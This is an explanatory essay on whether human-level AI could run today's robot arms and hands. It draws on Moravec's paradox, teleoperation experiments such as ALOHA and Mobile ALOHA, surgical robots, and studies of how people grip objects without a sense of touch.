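# Whether human-level AI would solve robot control on existing robot hardware

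## The question, and what Moravec's paradox says about it

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics concerned with grasping, moving and using objects. Robot arms have helped build cars for decades, but they mostly repeat set motions in surroundings that engineers have arranged for them, and people still do most work with varied, floppy or fragile things. One common account of what is missing starts from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. Teleoperators can already do much household and bench work with an ordinary robot arm, so on this account the hardware is good enough and human-level AI would quickly close the gap. The other common account is that robots lack the touch, strength, speed and durability of human hands, and that these will take years of separate development whatever happens in AI. Rodney Brooks, a co-creator of the Roomba vacuum cleaner whom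 The New York Times has portrayed as a sceptic of robots that can do everything a person can, emphasises touch.

If existing robot bodies are good enough, factories could run without people fairly soon after human-level AI arrives, because the kinds of machine it would control are already on sale. If they are not, that would have to wait until engineers build better hands, and forecasters have tried to estimate the delay.

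### Moravec's paradox

Much of the argument goes back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. This is Moravec's paradox. The usual illustration is chess, where choosing a winning move has proved easier to automate than picking up the piece.

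Moravec was drawing on laboratory experience. The first robots that joined a camera to an arm, around 1965, worked with bright cubes on a dark tabletop. They used more powerful computers and longer programs than the ones that had already done well at chess, geometry and calculus. Yet Moravec recalled in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that they could find and grab a block only sometimes, with luck.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the ones that did it badly left fewer descendants. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still clumsy at it. Long division, for example, feels hard because we do it with brain tissue that evolved for something else.

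Moravec's 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* estimates the computing power of the human brain. The image-processing layer of the retina makes about 10 million detections of edges and motion a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each, so the layer does the work of a computer running a billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much. Scaling up by weight and rounding gives 100 trillion instructions a second, at least a million times what a typical personal computer of the day could manage. On this reckoning, robots were bad at handling things because their computers were far too weak.

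Moravec thought robots lacked only the mind. He wrote in the same article that arms and other mechanisms "adequate for manual work already exist", and said much the same a year later in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000). He also said it would count against his account if skills continued to elude robots after their computers matched a whole brain. That condition is now roughly testable. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, similar in raw processing power to a single H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for data centres. Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion is the bottom of that range. Robots are still poor at handling objects even though such chips exist, so a shortage of computing power can't fully explain the problem. Erdil concludes that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks.

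Erdil, a former researcher at the forecasting and data group Epoch AI, also revises the evolutionary explanation. Moravec wrote of a billion years of experience encoded in the brain, but the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes, while the strengths of the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes. Evolution can therefore have shaped the brain's layout, its way of learning and the organs that serve it, but can't have encoded the experience itself. Age alone also doesn't make a skill hard to copy. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange data far faster than any animal. The skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that selection kept working on it. Erdil argues that nearly everyone ends up about equally good at such skills, and that we mistake the lack of variation for ease. He expects AI to automate mathematics and software engineering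 before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies the same idea to American jobs, using the spread in human performance as one of its four proxies.

Natural selection shaped skin, tendons and muscles as well as the nerves that drive them. If long optimisation makes something hard to reproduce, that applies to the hand as much as to the motor cortex. The paradox therefore doesn't establish that only software is missing, and Moravec's confidence in existing robot bodies needs a separate argument.

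The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it by taking a sample of tasks, rating how hard each is for people and for AI, and plotting one against the other. Researchers instead cite memorable cases. Measuring the brightness of an image and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both people and machines, and predicting hit songs or stock prices is hard for both, but researchers seldom discuss such tasks because they make dull research topics. Once these are excluded, the remaining tasks are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other. Narayanan also notes that object recognition was a standard example of the paradox until a deep learning breakthrough around 2012, which used ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book. He sees no reason why robotics could not have a similar breakthrough.

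A reader replying at AI as Normal Technology objected that nobody meant Moravec's paradox to cover all tasks. That seems true of Moravec, whose original claim was mostly about how much computation different skills need, a distinction that *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* also draws. It is less true of people who have used the paradox to make forecasts. In 2014, Wei cited it in *Moravec's Paradox and self-driving cars* to argue that, for the foreseeable future, someone would have to sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Driverless cars now carry passengers. They took years to arrive, so the forecast had some value, but it gave no way to tell whether the problem would be solved slowly or never.

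Narayanan's case against treating the paradox as a law seems strong. Still, AI has repeatedly become good at abstract tasks without becoming good at handling objects. That is reason enough not to assume that an AI that can do any desk job could also run a robot arm. But it doesn't show how long the gap will last or whether the arm itself is good enough.

### The parts of a robot that handles things

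A robot arm moves the gripper or hand at its end into place. An object's pose has three coordinates of position and three of orientation, so an arm needs at least six joints to reach any pose, as Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, explains in *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*. A gripper most often has two parallel jaws, while a robot hand has jointed fingers. Engineers compare hands by their degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways they can move. A human hand is usually said to have about 27. The company 1X has announced a hand with 25 for its household robot NEO. Nakamura (2026), in *現実世界と向き合うための「手」に注目するロボット企業たち*, reports that tendon-like cables move the hand and that it can detect slipping.

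Each joint is driven by an actuator, which is a motor and any gears or tendons connecting it to the joint. Around 2016, robot builders began to replace heavy hydraulics with electric motors that sense the forces pushing back on them. Punto Informatico's *I robot umanoidi fanno kung fu, ma non sanno aprire una porta* credits this design to Sangbae Kim of MIT. Such motors give a robot some proprioception, the sense of where its limbs are and what forces they exert.

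Cameras supply most of the rest of the information. Some robots also have force sensors, often at the wrist, and tactile sensors on the fingers, which measure pressure, slip, vibration or shape at the point of contact. Touch is where robots trail people most clearly. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, and although some companies have packed thousands into a robotic fingertip, none has made them survive heavy use. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the top robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity but still fall short in sensitivity, for example in finding a single grain of sand by touch.

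The controller is the computer and software that move the robot. In many recent robots, part of it is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Whatever software it uses, the controller repeatedly reads the sensors, estimates where the gripper and the object are, picks a small next movement and sends commands to the actuators. There are usually at least two nested control loops. A fast inner loop keeps each joint at its commanded position or force, while a slower outer loop uses sensor data about the scene to determine where the hand should go. In teleoperation, a person takes over the outer loop while the computer keeps running the inner one.

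The control loop has to cope with several sources of error. The cameras misjudge where a wine glass stands, and the arm doesn't stop exactly where the controller sent it. Contact is also hard to predict. If you push a pencil across a table with one finger, it soon swings away in a direction that depends on microscopic details of the surfaces. Goldberg says no sensor or model will ever predict that motion exactly. People don't predict it either, but put their fingers around the pencil so it can't get away and then close them, a trick roboticists call caging. Good manipulation relies heavily on strategies that tolerate uncertainty, and a clever controller might find such strategies for a fairly crude gripper. Strategies that depend on feeling the contact also require a sensor that can detect it.

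### The software argument

The case that existing bodies suffice runs like this, for any given task and robot:

1. A person steering this robot can do the task.
2. Human-level AI can do at the controls whatever a person can do there.
3. So the hardware suffices for that task, and human-level AI could do it without a better body.

The person's success shows that the robot's body can do the task under some controller. Concluding that the robot could work alone also requires the claim about AI.

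Plenty of evidence supports the claim about human operators. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, almost certainly under remote control, and Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) concludes that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software wasn't. For *RoboWits* (2026), a set of robot problems that require improvisation, three people controlled a simulated robot on 60 randomly chosen tasks and solved them all, with two minutes for each attempt. However, a simulated gripper doesn't wear out, and its contact with objects is only as difficult as the simulator makes it.

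But the argument has to be made separately for each task, and for some tasks no operator succeeds. In *Software and Hardware for General Robots*, Jang (2020) describes a 2008 video of a teleoperated PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, tidying a room. He then lists household jobs that neither the PR2 nor the Stretch, a simpler robot with one telescoping arm, can do: picking lint off the floor under a table, changing a light bulb while standing on a chair, and opening a resealable bag of dates. Better control would not enable a wheeled robot to stand on a chair. Robot bodies have improved since 2020, so the list has probably shrunk, but full automation means that no step needs human hands, so a few steps the robot can't do are enough to prevent it. An operator may also fail because of a poor view or a lack of force feedback (information about contact forces passed back to the controls),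 in which case the fault could lie in the link between operator and robot rather than in the robot itself.

Speed is a separate concern. By the argument's standard, a person who takes five minutes to do a thirty-second job by remote control has succeeded, but a factory couldn't use a robot that slow. How much an AI would help depends on why the robot is slow. If the delay comes from clumsy controls, an AI connected directly to the robot could avoid it. According to Punto Informatico, however, robots that handle things gently often move slowly to make up for their missing sense of touch, since low speed gives the software time to detect a developing error. A human-level AI using the same hardware might well have to move slowly too.

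A short demonstration can't show how reliable a robot is. Buyers of industrial mobile robots in the 1980s and 1990s routinely rejected machines that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Moravec estimated that customers wanted at least six months between problems. Those problems were mostly navigation failures, which better software can fix. Parts also wear out, and intelligence can't stop a wire from fatiguing, though a careful controller might bend it less. Hindustan Times reports that the robot maker Reflex wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. The reliability needed also depends on the job. In Goldberg's example, a warehouse can tolerate dropping 1% of its packages, but that failure rate would be too high for surgery.

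The claim that AI would match the human operator is the remaining weak point, because a person at the controls has a lifetime of practice with a body. Jang filmed himself opening that bag of dates and counted about 14 motor and cognitive skills in 36 seconds, among them adjusting his grip when it slipped and levering the seal apart with his thumb knuckles. He had noticed none of them until he went through the video frame by frame. Experts can also find it hard to explain what their hands do. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) describes a Harvard graduate student who has operated on the brains of mice hundreds of times and still struggles to tell a trainee how she finds the right spot. Text contains little of this knowledge, so an AI would have to learn it from video, recorded demonstrations or practice. It might learn quickly, since many robots can pool their experience,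 but that prediction needs its own evidence.

### Two readings of "human-level AI"

Whether one can doubt that human-level AI would control a robot as well as a human operator depends on what "human-level" means. If it means able to do everything a human mind can do, including moving a body, the claim is true by definition. But then an AI that excels at mathematics isn't human-level until it can also control a robot as well as a person can, so the difficulty of robot control affects when human-level AI arrives. If "human-level" means matching skilled people at cognitive work done through a computer, whether the same system can control a robot arm is an empirical question.

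People easily switch between the two meanings. Someone might forecast human-level AI from AI's progress at programming and research, which is evidence about cognitive work, and then conclude that robot control will be solved the day it arrives. That conclusion follows only if the term includes motor skill. From here on, "human-level AI" has the narrower, cognitive meaning, because the broader one would settle the question by definition.

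Sources disagree about whether abstract reasoning can be separated from physical skill. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system can be intelligent with no knowledge of the physical world, and that it could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, though having one makes the learning much easier. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that humans are themselves specialists in the tasks they evolved for, which would make "human-level" a profile of strengths rather than a point on a scale. Narayanan, by contrast, suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning, and that human reasoning builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years. His view supports the software argument, because if good reasoning about the open world needs physical common sense, an AI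 that matched people at cognitive work would already have some of what an operator knows.

Some robotics companies plan on a division of labour. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that firms like his should build skills lasting five to ten minutes, and that he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-range planning. If this division works, human-level AI in the cognitive sense would supply the planner, but robotics firms would still have to supply the intelligence for physical skills. Jang doubts that anyone can separate the two so neatly. He asked readers of his essay to count the grasps in his 36-second video, and wasn't sure himself where one ended and the next began.

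## People operating robots by remote control

People who argue that software, not hardware, limits robots often cite a video of PR1, a two-armed robot that a Stanford group built in the late 2000s. A person steers PR1 throughout the video as it rolls around a living room, puts away toys and brings a beer to someone on the couch. *Mobile ALOHA* (Fu, Zhao and Finn, 2024) describes the controls as two haptic devices, which are hand controls that can push back, and foot pedals for the wheeled base. Stanford University's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* also lists a video called "PR1 Hits Someone" and others of the robot unloading a dishwasher and feeding someone.

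Ken Salisbury, who led the project, told Stanford Engineering that roboticists could already do many of the basics, such as building a hand or moving an arm quickly to a precise position. The difficulty was combining them in one machine, which he compared to building the first personal computer. IEEE Spectrum calls PR1 the predecessor of PR2, the wheeled robot whose limits Jang listed. Willow Garage, the robotics incubator behind PR2, began selling it in 2010 at a list price of US$400,000, according to the IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2014).

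Willow Garage also tried to turn remote control into a service. IEEE Spectrum's *The Heaphy Project* describes a plan to train remote workers to operate robot servants, which nearly became a separate company. Because the robots were so expensive, the outcome is weak evidence about what the operators could do.

### Is intelligence the bottleneck?

Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 that researchers who train robots by machine learning like to show the PR1 video. He concluded from it that a robot with a human brain wouldn't be far behind a person. With a bit of money and engineering, he said, "we can kind of close the hardware gap almost", but "the big bottleneck right now is really the mind".

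Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose AI models for robots, makes the same case more forcefully. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he said roboticists have "been always bottlenecked on intelligence". He said teleoperated robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago, and even simple grippers could have chopped vegetables if anyone had known how to make a robot control them.

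Physical Intelligence has a commercial interest in this view. It supplies the controller and relies on other people's robots, so its plan works best if those robots are already good enough. But Levine, a co-founder, was already making the argument in 2020, several years before the company started. Companies that develop robot hands tend to emphasise hands. Sanctuary AI's *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* promotes the firm's own touch sensors, which it says not all of its competitors are working on. It also says that people control the robots in most of the videos in one of the company's video series, partly to test the hardware. Training an AI to pick up a glass is of little use if the robot's hand can't grasp one, and a human operator can check that first.

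Levine and Hausman make a narrower claim than the software argument, because both are describing what limits robots today. When an interviewer suggested that better hardware might raise the ceiling on what robots can do, but that robots haven't yet reached the floor, Hausman agreed and added that even simple robots don't yet perform as well as a human operator. That could be true even if removing the current bottleneck would expose another. Levine was also cautious in his interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025). His median estimate was five years until robots can run a household on their own, but when Patel asked how much of all physical work they might do by then, he said he didn't know enough about that work to give a percentage.

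Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that today's robots couldn't do many human jobs even with a perfect controller, because their hands are too weak and feel too little. A reader commented that after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, all robotics would be no harder than teleoperated robotics. The reader wrote that people get good at using an arbitrary teleoperated robot "after hours not years of practice", and wouldn't call the event a true intelligence explosion if AIs weren't substantially better at it than people. This makes motor skill part of the definition, as the broad reading of "human-level AI" does, but experiments can check the claim about hours of practice.

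### Fine work with cheap arms

Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* that fine manipulation is possible with a system that cost less than $20,000, about the price of one research-grade arm. The operator of this system, ALOHA, moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy their joint positions 50 times a second. Each follower has six joints and a two-jaw gripper, which gives the pair 14 degrees of freedom. Zhao and colleagues note that Central Research Laboratories was building leader-follower systems for handling hazardous material by 1953. Motors and arms have since become much cheaper.

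With ALOHA, people have threaded cable ties, taken credit cards out of wallets, pushed a 288-pin memory module into a computer's motherboard and juggled a ping-pong ball on a paddle. Surprisingly, they did this with imprecise arms. A follower arm can end up 5 to 8 mm from where its controller sent it, yet the hole in one of the cable ties measured 4 mm by 1.5 mm. The operators could see when the tip of the tie was off to one side and nudge it back. Zhao and colleagues point out that people's sense of where their own hands are also falls far short of industrial precision, and people correct for it by eye in the same way. This is good evidence for the software argument, since the operators made up for a defect in the machine.

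Zhao and colleagues also compared ALOHA with the Shadow Teleoperation System, which has two jointed robot hands and costs at least $400,000. They tried to repeat 15 tasks from demonstration videos of the Shadow system, using similar objects. With two-jaw grippers, they managed 14 in about the same time, including picking up an egg, using a pipette and playing Jenga. The exception was rolling two Baoding balls around in one hand, which requires fingers. This choice of tasks should have favoured the Shadow system, since people presumably film such videos to show off its hands.

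ALOHA is fixed to a table. For Mobile ALOHA, Fu and colleagues mounted the arms on a wheeled base made for warehouses and tied the operator to it at the waist. The operator moves the base by walking forwards or backwards, with their hands still on the leader arms. The base adds two degrees of freedom, for 16 in total, and the robot cost $32,000 including its battery and computer. Fu and colleagues list about two dozen tasks it can do under human control, such as cracking eggs, mincing garlic, zipping up a jacket and helping someone shave. It can also run for hours, long enough to cook a three-course meal or clean a public bathroom.

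Mobile ALOHA's arms sit at a fixed height and reach no lower than 65 cm, so low cupboards, ovens and dishwashers are awkward for it. In *BEHAVIOR ROBOT SUITE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the objects involved in a catalogue of 1,000 household activities cluster at four heights, roughly 1.4 m, 0.9 m, 0.5 m and 0.1 m above the floor. Mobile ALOHA can't reach the lower two, and no controller could change that. Jiang and colleagues instead used the Galaxea R1, a wheeled robot whose torso bends and squats so its grippers can reach from the floor to 2 m. Each arm can carry 5 kg, compared with 750 g for an ALOHA arm. People operated the R1 to collect demonstrations of cleaning a toilet, taking out the rubbish and putting boxes on shelves.

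The controls for the R1 cost under $500 and provide force feedback without force sensors. They are two small arms with motors in the joints, and the motors pull each joint towards the position of the matching joint on the robot. If the robot's arm runs into a table and stops, the operator's control arm gets ahead of it and the motors pull back, roughly in proportion to the gap. The operator feels this as resistance and can tell that the arm has hit something, but can't feel the texture of the surface or the first slight slip of an object between the jaws.

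### How fast people learn

For simple jobs, people seem to learn to operate a robot remotely even faster than the reader's "hours not years." Fu and colleagues recruited eight computer science students, four of whom had never teleoperated a robot, and let them try Mobile ALOHA for three minutes. The students then watched an expert and attempted two new tasks five times each. By the fifth attempt, their average time had fallen from 46 seconds to 28 for wiping up spilled wine and from 75 seconds to 36 for a task involving a cabinet, approaching the expert's speed.

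But these people already knew how to manipulate objects. They knew how wine spreads and how cabinet doors swing, and the leader arms let them use their own reaching and grasping skills almost directly. Levine thought in 2020 that someone who had never used a joystick to control a robot arm could probably open a door with it if their life depended on it, but that they would be drawing on an "iceberg of knowledge" built up over a lifetime. The experiments therefore show that people who already have that knowledge can easily master an ordinary robot arm.

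### How slow operators are, and why

Even practised operators are slow, and some of the delay comes from the controls. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of how often the robot receives new commands. Six people threaded a cable tie and separated two stacked plastic cups while the system read their movements either 50 or 5 times a second. At the lower rate, the average time rose from 20 to 33 seconds for the cable tie and from 10 to 16 seconds for the cups. The robot was otherwise the same, so it could work faster than the lower rate allowed.

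An AI might also have this handicap. Zhao and colleagues chose five commands a second because some large neural networks were controlling robots at about that rate. An AI mounted on the robot has no transmission delay, but it needs time to compute, and a model large enough to reason well may react too slowly. One remedy is to have the model plan about a second of movement at a time. The robot then moves smoothly but is less able to react to a surprise within that second.

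A better way to test the controls is to compare them with moving the robot by hand. In *ALOHA Lightning*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) attached handles to the grippers of two robot arms so that a person could hold the arms and move them through a task directly, while motors cancelled out the arms' weight. Seven volunteers with little or no teleoperation experience each practised for three minutes and then inserted a battery into a remote control ten times, both this way and with leader arms like ALOHA's. They were up to three times as fast when they held the robot itself. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the difference to sitting closer to the work and feeling the contact.

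In this set-up the person's muscles help to move the robot, so the volunteers' times don't show that the motors alone could work that fast. To test this, Yao and colleagues trained controllers on 50 examples of each task and had the robot work alone, using only its cameras and readings of its joint positions. They did the same with examples recorded by remote control. They also ran the remote-control version at double speed to see whether it was slow only because it copied the operators' caution.

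| Task | Learned from remote control | The same, at double rate | Learned from hand-guided arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating two cups | 8.8 s (75% success) | 5.5 s (65%) | 4.0 s (90%) |
| Inserting a battery | 17.9 s (55%) | 12.9 s (15%) | 5.7 s (85%) |
| Clearing four dishes | 16.1 s (90%) | 9.3 s (85%) | 6.8 s (100%) |

The robot was between 2.2 and 3.1 times as fast when it had learned from hand-guided examples, and it succeeded more often. Yao and colleagues describe the faster times as close to average human speed. If that is right, ordinary remote control slowed these tasks by a factor of two or three, and most of the slowdown came from the link between person and robot. This conclusion depends on the two set-ups having used comparable arms, and it covers only short jobs with light objects. Playing the slow movements back faster didn't work, especially for the battery, so an AI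 would have to learn to move quickly rather than just speed up a careful operator's movements.

In another of their tasks, one arm tosses a soft ball and the other catches it. Yao and colleagues couldn't do this by remote control. Working on its own, the robot did it in under two seconds, though it caught the ball only half the time. The original arms were also an obstacle, so for this task alone Yao and colleagues switched to a different model with joints that turn faster and with less friction.

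Computing time slowed the robot too. In one comparison, the controller smoothed the robot's movements by calculating a new plan at every step and averaging it with earlier ones. With this method, inserting the battery took 10.2 seconds instead of 5.7. Yao and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra processing. An onboard AI would have to use faster computers or plan less often to avoid it.

Operators who are far from the robot have further handicaps. If there is a delay between moving the controls and seeing the result, they have to go slowly or keep stopping to check. Flat video also makes it hard to judge whether a gripper is above an object or in front of it. The people using Mobile ALOHA avoided both problems because they walked behind the robot and watched the scene directly. This makes their success slightly less convincing as a test of the robot. It showed that the robot's body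 was adequate when guided by a person who had two good eyes and could lean over for a better look, but the robot itself has only three webcams.

Cameras seem to be enough for many jobs, since controllers that learned from ALOHA's operators could do several of the same tasks using only cameras. They struggled when objects were hard to see. One controller succeeded only 20% of the time at threading a black Velcro tie through its own loop, and Zhao and colleagues note that the tie filled a tiny part of the image and barely stood out from the background. That is a hardware limit, but a better camera and a paler tabletop would probably remove much of it.

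### What operators couldn't do

ALOHA's operators could not do some tasks however long they took, and Zhao and colleagues report three reasons. Opening a child-proof pill bottle takes several fingers on each hand, because one hand has to hold the bottle and press a tab while the other twists the lid. Opening a sealed bottle of water or pulling off a jammed marker cap takes more force than the cheap motors can produce. Lifting the end of a roll of packing tape or opening a drinks can takes something like a fingernail, which the grippers lack despite their thin edges. These are limits of the hardware, so an AI controlling it would face them too.

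These are limits of ALOHA, though, and the question covers every robot on the market. The R1 is stronger, the Shadow hands can roll Baoding balls, and an industrial arm can lift a car, as Levine pointed out in 2020. A single machine that combines these abilities would be harder to find. According to Inference Magazine, an average man can lift at least 20 kg off the ground with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kg and the Shadow hand only 4 kg. Replacing ALOHA's grippers with Shadow hands would therefore add fingers but still leave the robot much weaker than a person. Several specialised machines could share the work in a factory, but a household robot has to open jars and pick up eggs with the same pair of hands, unless it can change tools.

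Jointed hands are also expensive to maintain, which is partly why Zhao and colleagues chose two-jaw grippers. They designed ALOHA to be easy to repair "when it inevitably breaks". Laboratories can tolerate breakdowns because a researcher is usually there to replace a motor. None of these experiments measured how long a robot can keep working before something fails, and the PR1 videos don't show it either.

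In some cases the operator lacked information rather than strength or fingers. Zhao and colleagues tried unwrapping sweets by pulling both ends of the wrapper and then prying open the seam. The seam could end up anywhere around the sweet, and even the operators, who had to look for a break in the wrapper's printed pattern, had trouble finding it. A person unwrapping the sweet by hand could feel for the seam with a fingertip. Whether this is a limit of the link or of the robot depends on the robot's sensors. If the gripper had been able to feel the seam, the problem would have been that the link didn't pass the sensation on to the operator. But ALOHA's controllers had only images and joint positions, so an AI would also have had to find the seam from images. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their faster system. They say it can't learn skills that depend on sensing contact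 in detail, and they hope to add touch sensors.

### Surgery with and without force feedback

Surgical robots show what operators can do when money is less of a constraint. The best known is the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console, close enough to the patient that delay is negligible, with a 3D view inside the patient that lets them judge depth. Small instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements. For more than two decades after the da Vinci went on sale in 2000, it gave surgeons little or no force feedback. They still sutured with it, judging how hard they were pulling by how the tissue and thread moved.

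The da Vinci 5, which American regulators cleared in 2024, can measure the forces at the tips of special instruments and pass them back to the surgeon's hands. Intuitive, which sells the machine, reports that surgeons using this feature in preclinical tests put up to 43% less force on tissue. That figure is a best case, and it doesn't show that patients recover better. But it fits the expectation that surgeons working by sight alone could finish the stitches while pulling harder than they needed to. An AI controlling one of the older machines would also have had to rely on sight, because those instruments had no force sensors at their tips.

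## People working without a sense of touch

A surgeon who operates through a robot loses the sense of touch and also has to work with unfamiliar instruments. Numbing someone's fingertips takes away part of their sense of touch but leaves them with the same hands and brain. Roland Johansson, who has studied human touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden, has two videos of a test like this. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with numb fingertips.

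In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks describes how the woman repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box, and then can't pick up one that has fallen on the table. She goes back to the box, straightens the matches, gets hold of one and fumbles as she tries to turn it the right way round. She eventually lights it, but it takes her four times as long, nearly half a minute.

The anaesthetic numbed only her fingertips. She could still feel with the rest of her fingers, the sensors in her muscles and tendons still registered stretch and force, and she could see what she was doing. She was roughly in the position of a robot that has cameras and can measure the forces in its joints, but has no tactile sensors in its fingertips.

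### How touch controls a grip

Most of the sensation the woman lost came from four types of touch receptor. The hand has about 17,000 of these receptors in its hairless skin, most densely in the fingertips. Meissner corpuscles respond to quick changes in the skin's shape, such as when a finger touches an object or the object starts to slip. Merkel cells respond to gentle, steady pressure and to edges. Deeper in the skin, Pacinian corpuscles detect vibrations of roughly 40 to 400 cycles a second, including those that travel up a tool when its far end hits something, and Ruffini endings detect stretching.

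One of the main uses of this information is to decide how hard to squeeze. When you hold an object between your finger and thumb, each presses on it with a force G. If the coefficient of friction between skin and object is μ, the two contacts can together support a load of at most 2μG. To hold up a load L, each digit must therefore press with a force of at least L/(2μ).

A 400 g glass of water weighs about 3.9 newtons (N). If μ is 0.5, each digit has to press with at least 3.9 N. Someone who adds a 20% safety margin presses with 4.7 N. If the glass is wet and μ is 0.35, the minimum rises to 5.6 N, so the glass slips from the same grip. Jerking the dry glass upwards at 2 metres per second squared adds about 20% to the load and uses up the whole margin.

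People keep their grip force only a fairly small margin above the minimum needed to prevent slipping, because always squeezing hard tires the muscles, breaks fragile things and makes it difficult to turn an object in the fingers. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* puts the margin at 10% to 20% above the minimum force. *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* gives a wider estimate of 20% to 50% of the force people actually use. At the top of that range, people squeeze twice as hard as necessary.

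*Roles of glabrous skin receptors and sensorimotor memory in automatic control* (Johansson and Westling, 1984) reports an experiment on how people set this margin. Nine people lifted a small object between finger and thumb. The experimenters changed its surface unpredictably between sandpaper, suede and silk, and kept the light too dim for anyone to see which it was. People started each lift with the force that had suited the previous surface, and began to adjust about a tenth of a second after touching the new one. If the object still slipped a little, they changed their grip 60 to 80 milliseconds after the slip began, usually without noticing anything, and kept to the new setting for the rest of the lift.

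Delhaye, Jarocka and colleagues (2021), in *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation*, studied the nerve signals behind such corrections. They slid a transparent surface across people's fingertips, filmed the skin through it and recorded from single nerve fibres. All the fibres responded to slips. People can also adjust their grip when there is no obvious slip, according to *The role of skin mechanics in contact force variation*.

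Corrections that take around a tenth of a second are too slow to guide every moment of a skilled movement, so the brain also predicts what the hand should feel and when. These predictions are sometimes wrong, as when someone who has just lifted an 800 g object expects the next to weigh the same and raises a 200 g one too fast and too high before the correction takes effect. An AI that predicted contact very well would need to correct itself less often, but it would still need a signal when a prediction failed. Cameras provide that signal only indirectly, for example when an object visibly moves.

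Three of Johansson and Westling's subjects repeated the task with a numb finger and thumb. At first they could lift the object when it was covered in sandpaper or suede, but usually not when it was covered in silk. Their fingers sometimes slid up the silk while the object stayed on the table, and they didn't automatically correct their grip. On the next attempt they deliberately squeezed harder. From then on they gripped hard whatever the surface, and the object rarely slipped.

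They also became slower. Normally people spent less than a tenth of a second tightening their grip before they began to lift. With numb fingers this took up to a second, by which time they were typically squeezing about five times as hard as usual. A robot without touch can use the same strategy to lift a hard object such as a spanner, but it would crush a soft one such as a raspberry.

Two of the subjects could make up for some of the missing information by remembering what their normal hand had felt. When they alternated hands, they gripped harder with the numb hand if the normal one had just lifted something slippery. An AI might similarly remember that silk is slippery or infer it from a camera image, but it wouldn't know that a particular piece was damp.

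### People who lost touch permanently

Local anaesthetic wears off too soon to show what people can do after years of practice. A few people have lost touch permanently, but most of those studied have lost proprioception as well. In *Manual motor performance in a deafferented man* (1982), Rothwell, Traub and colleagues described a man with severe damage to his sensory nerves but almost normal strength. With his eyes closed, he could move his fingers one at a time, draw figures in the air and move his thumb accurately through three different distances. Yet *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* quotes their description of his hands as "relatively useless to him in daily life" and adds that he could no longer do such tasks after about 30 seconds without sight.

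The likely reason for the contrast is that drawing in the air involves no contact, so he could repeat a movement he already knew. Using an object requires adjusting to its shifts and slips, which he couldn't feel. A robot that moves gracefully in a video may likewise have trouble as soon as it touches something.

Ian Waterman, an Englishman who lost touch and proprioception below the neck after an illness at age 19, recovered much more. The neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole recalls in Oxford University Press' *Movement without touch* that Waterman could still feel pain and temperature, and that the nerves controlling his muscles were unaffected. But at first he couldn't sit up, because he had no control over his body. He now walks by watching his legs. According to Oxford University Press (2016), he spent 17 months in rehabilitation and later set up a business checking how accessible hotels,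 trains and hospitals are.

Sight can also replace some of the missing sense of force. *The perceptions of force and of movement in a man* (1992) reports that a man with this condition could detect a difference of 20 g in a 200 g weight held in his hand when he could move his forearm and watch it. This was only slightly worse than other people can do. With his eyes shut, he could only distinguish 200 g from 400 g. *Proprioception in motor learning*, by Yousif, Cole and colleagues, reports that a man without proprioception could learn to compensate for a sideways push on his hand even when he couldn't see how far it had moved his hand.

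Waterman never regained the ability to move without thinking. Cole told the University of Birmingham that Waterman "has to think about movement the whole time". Kim Stenger, who was born without touch or proprioception, also relies on sight but uses it more instinctively. Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control* because they suspected that someone who had never had these senses might have learned to make some simple movements automatically.

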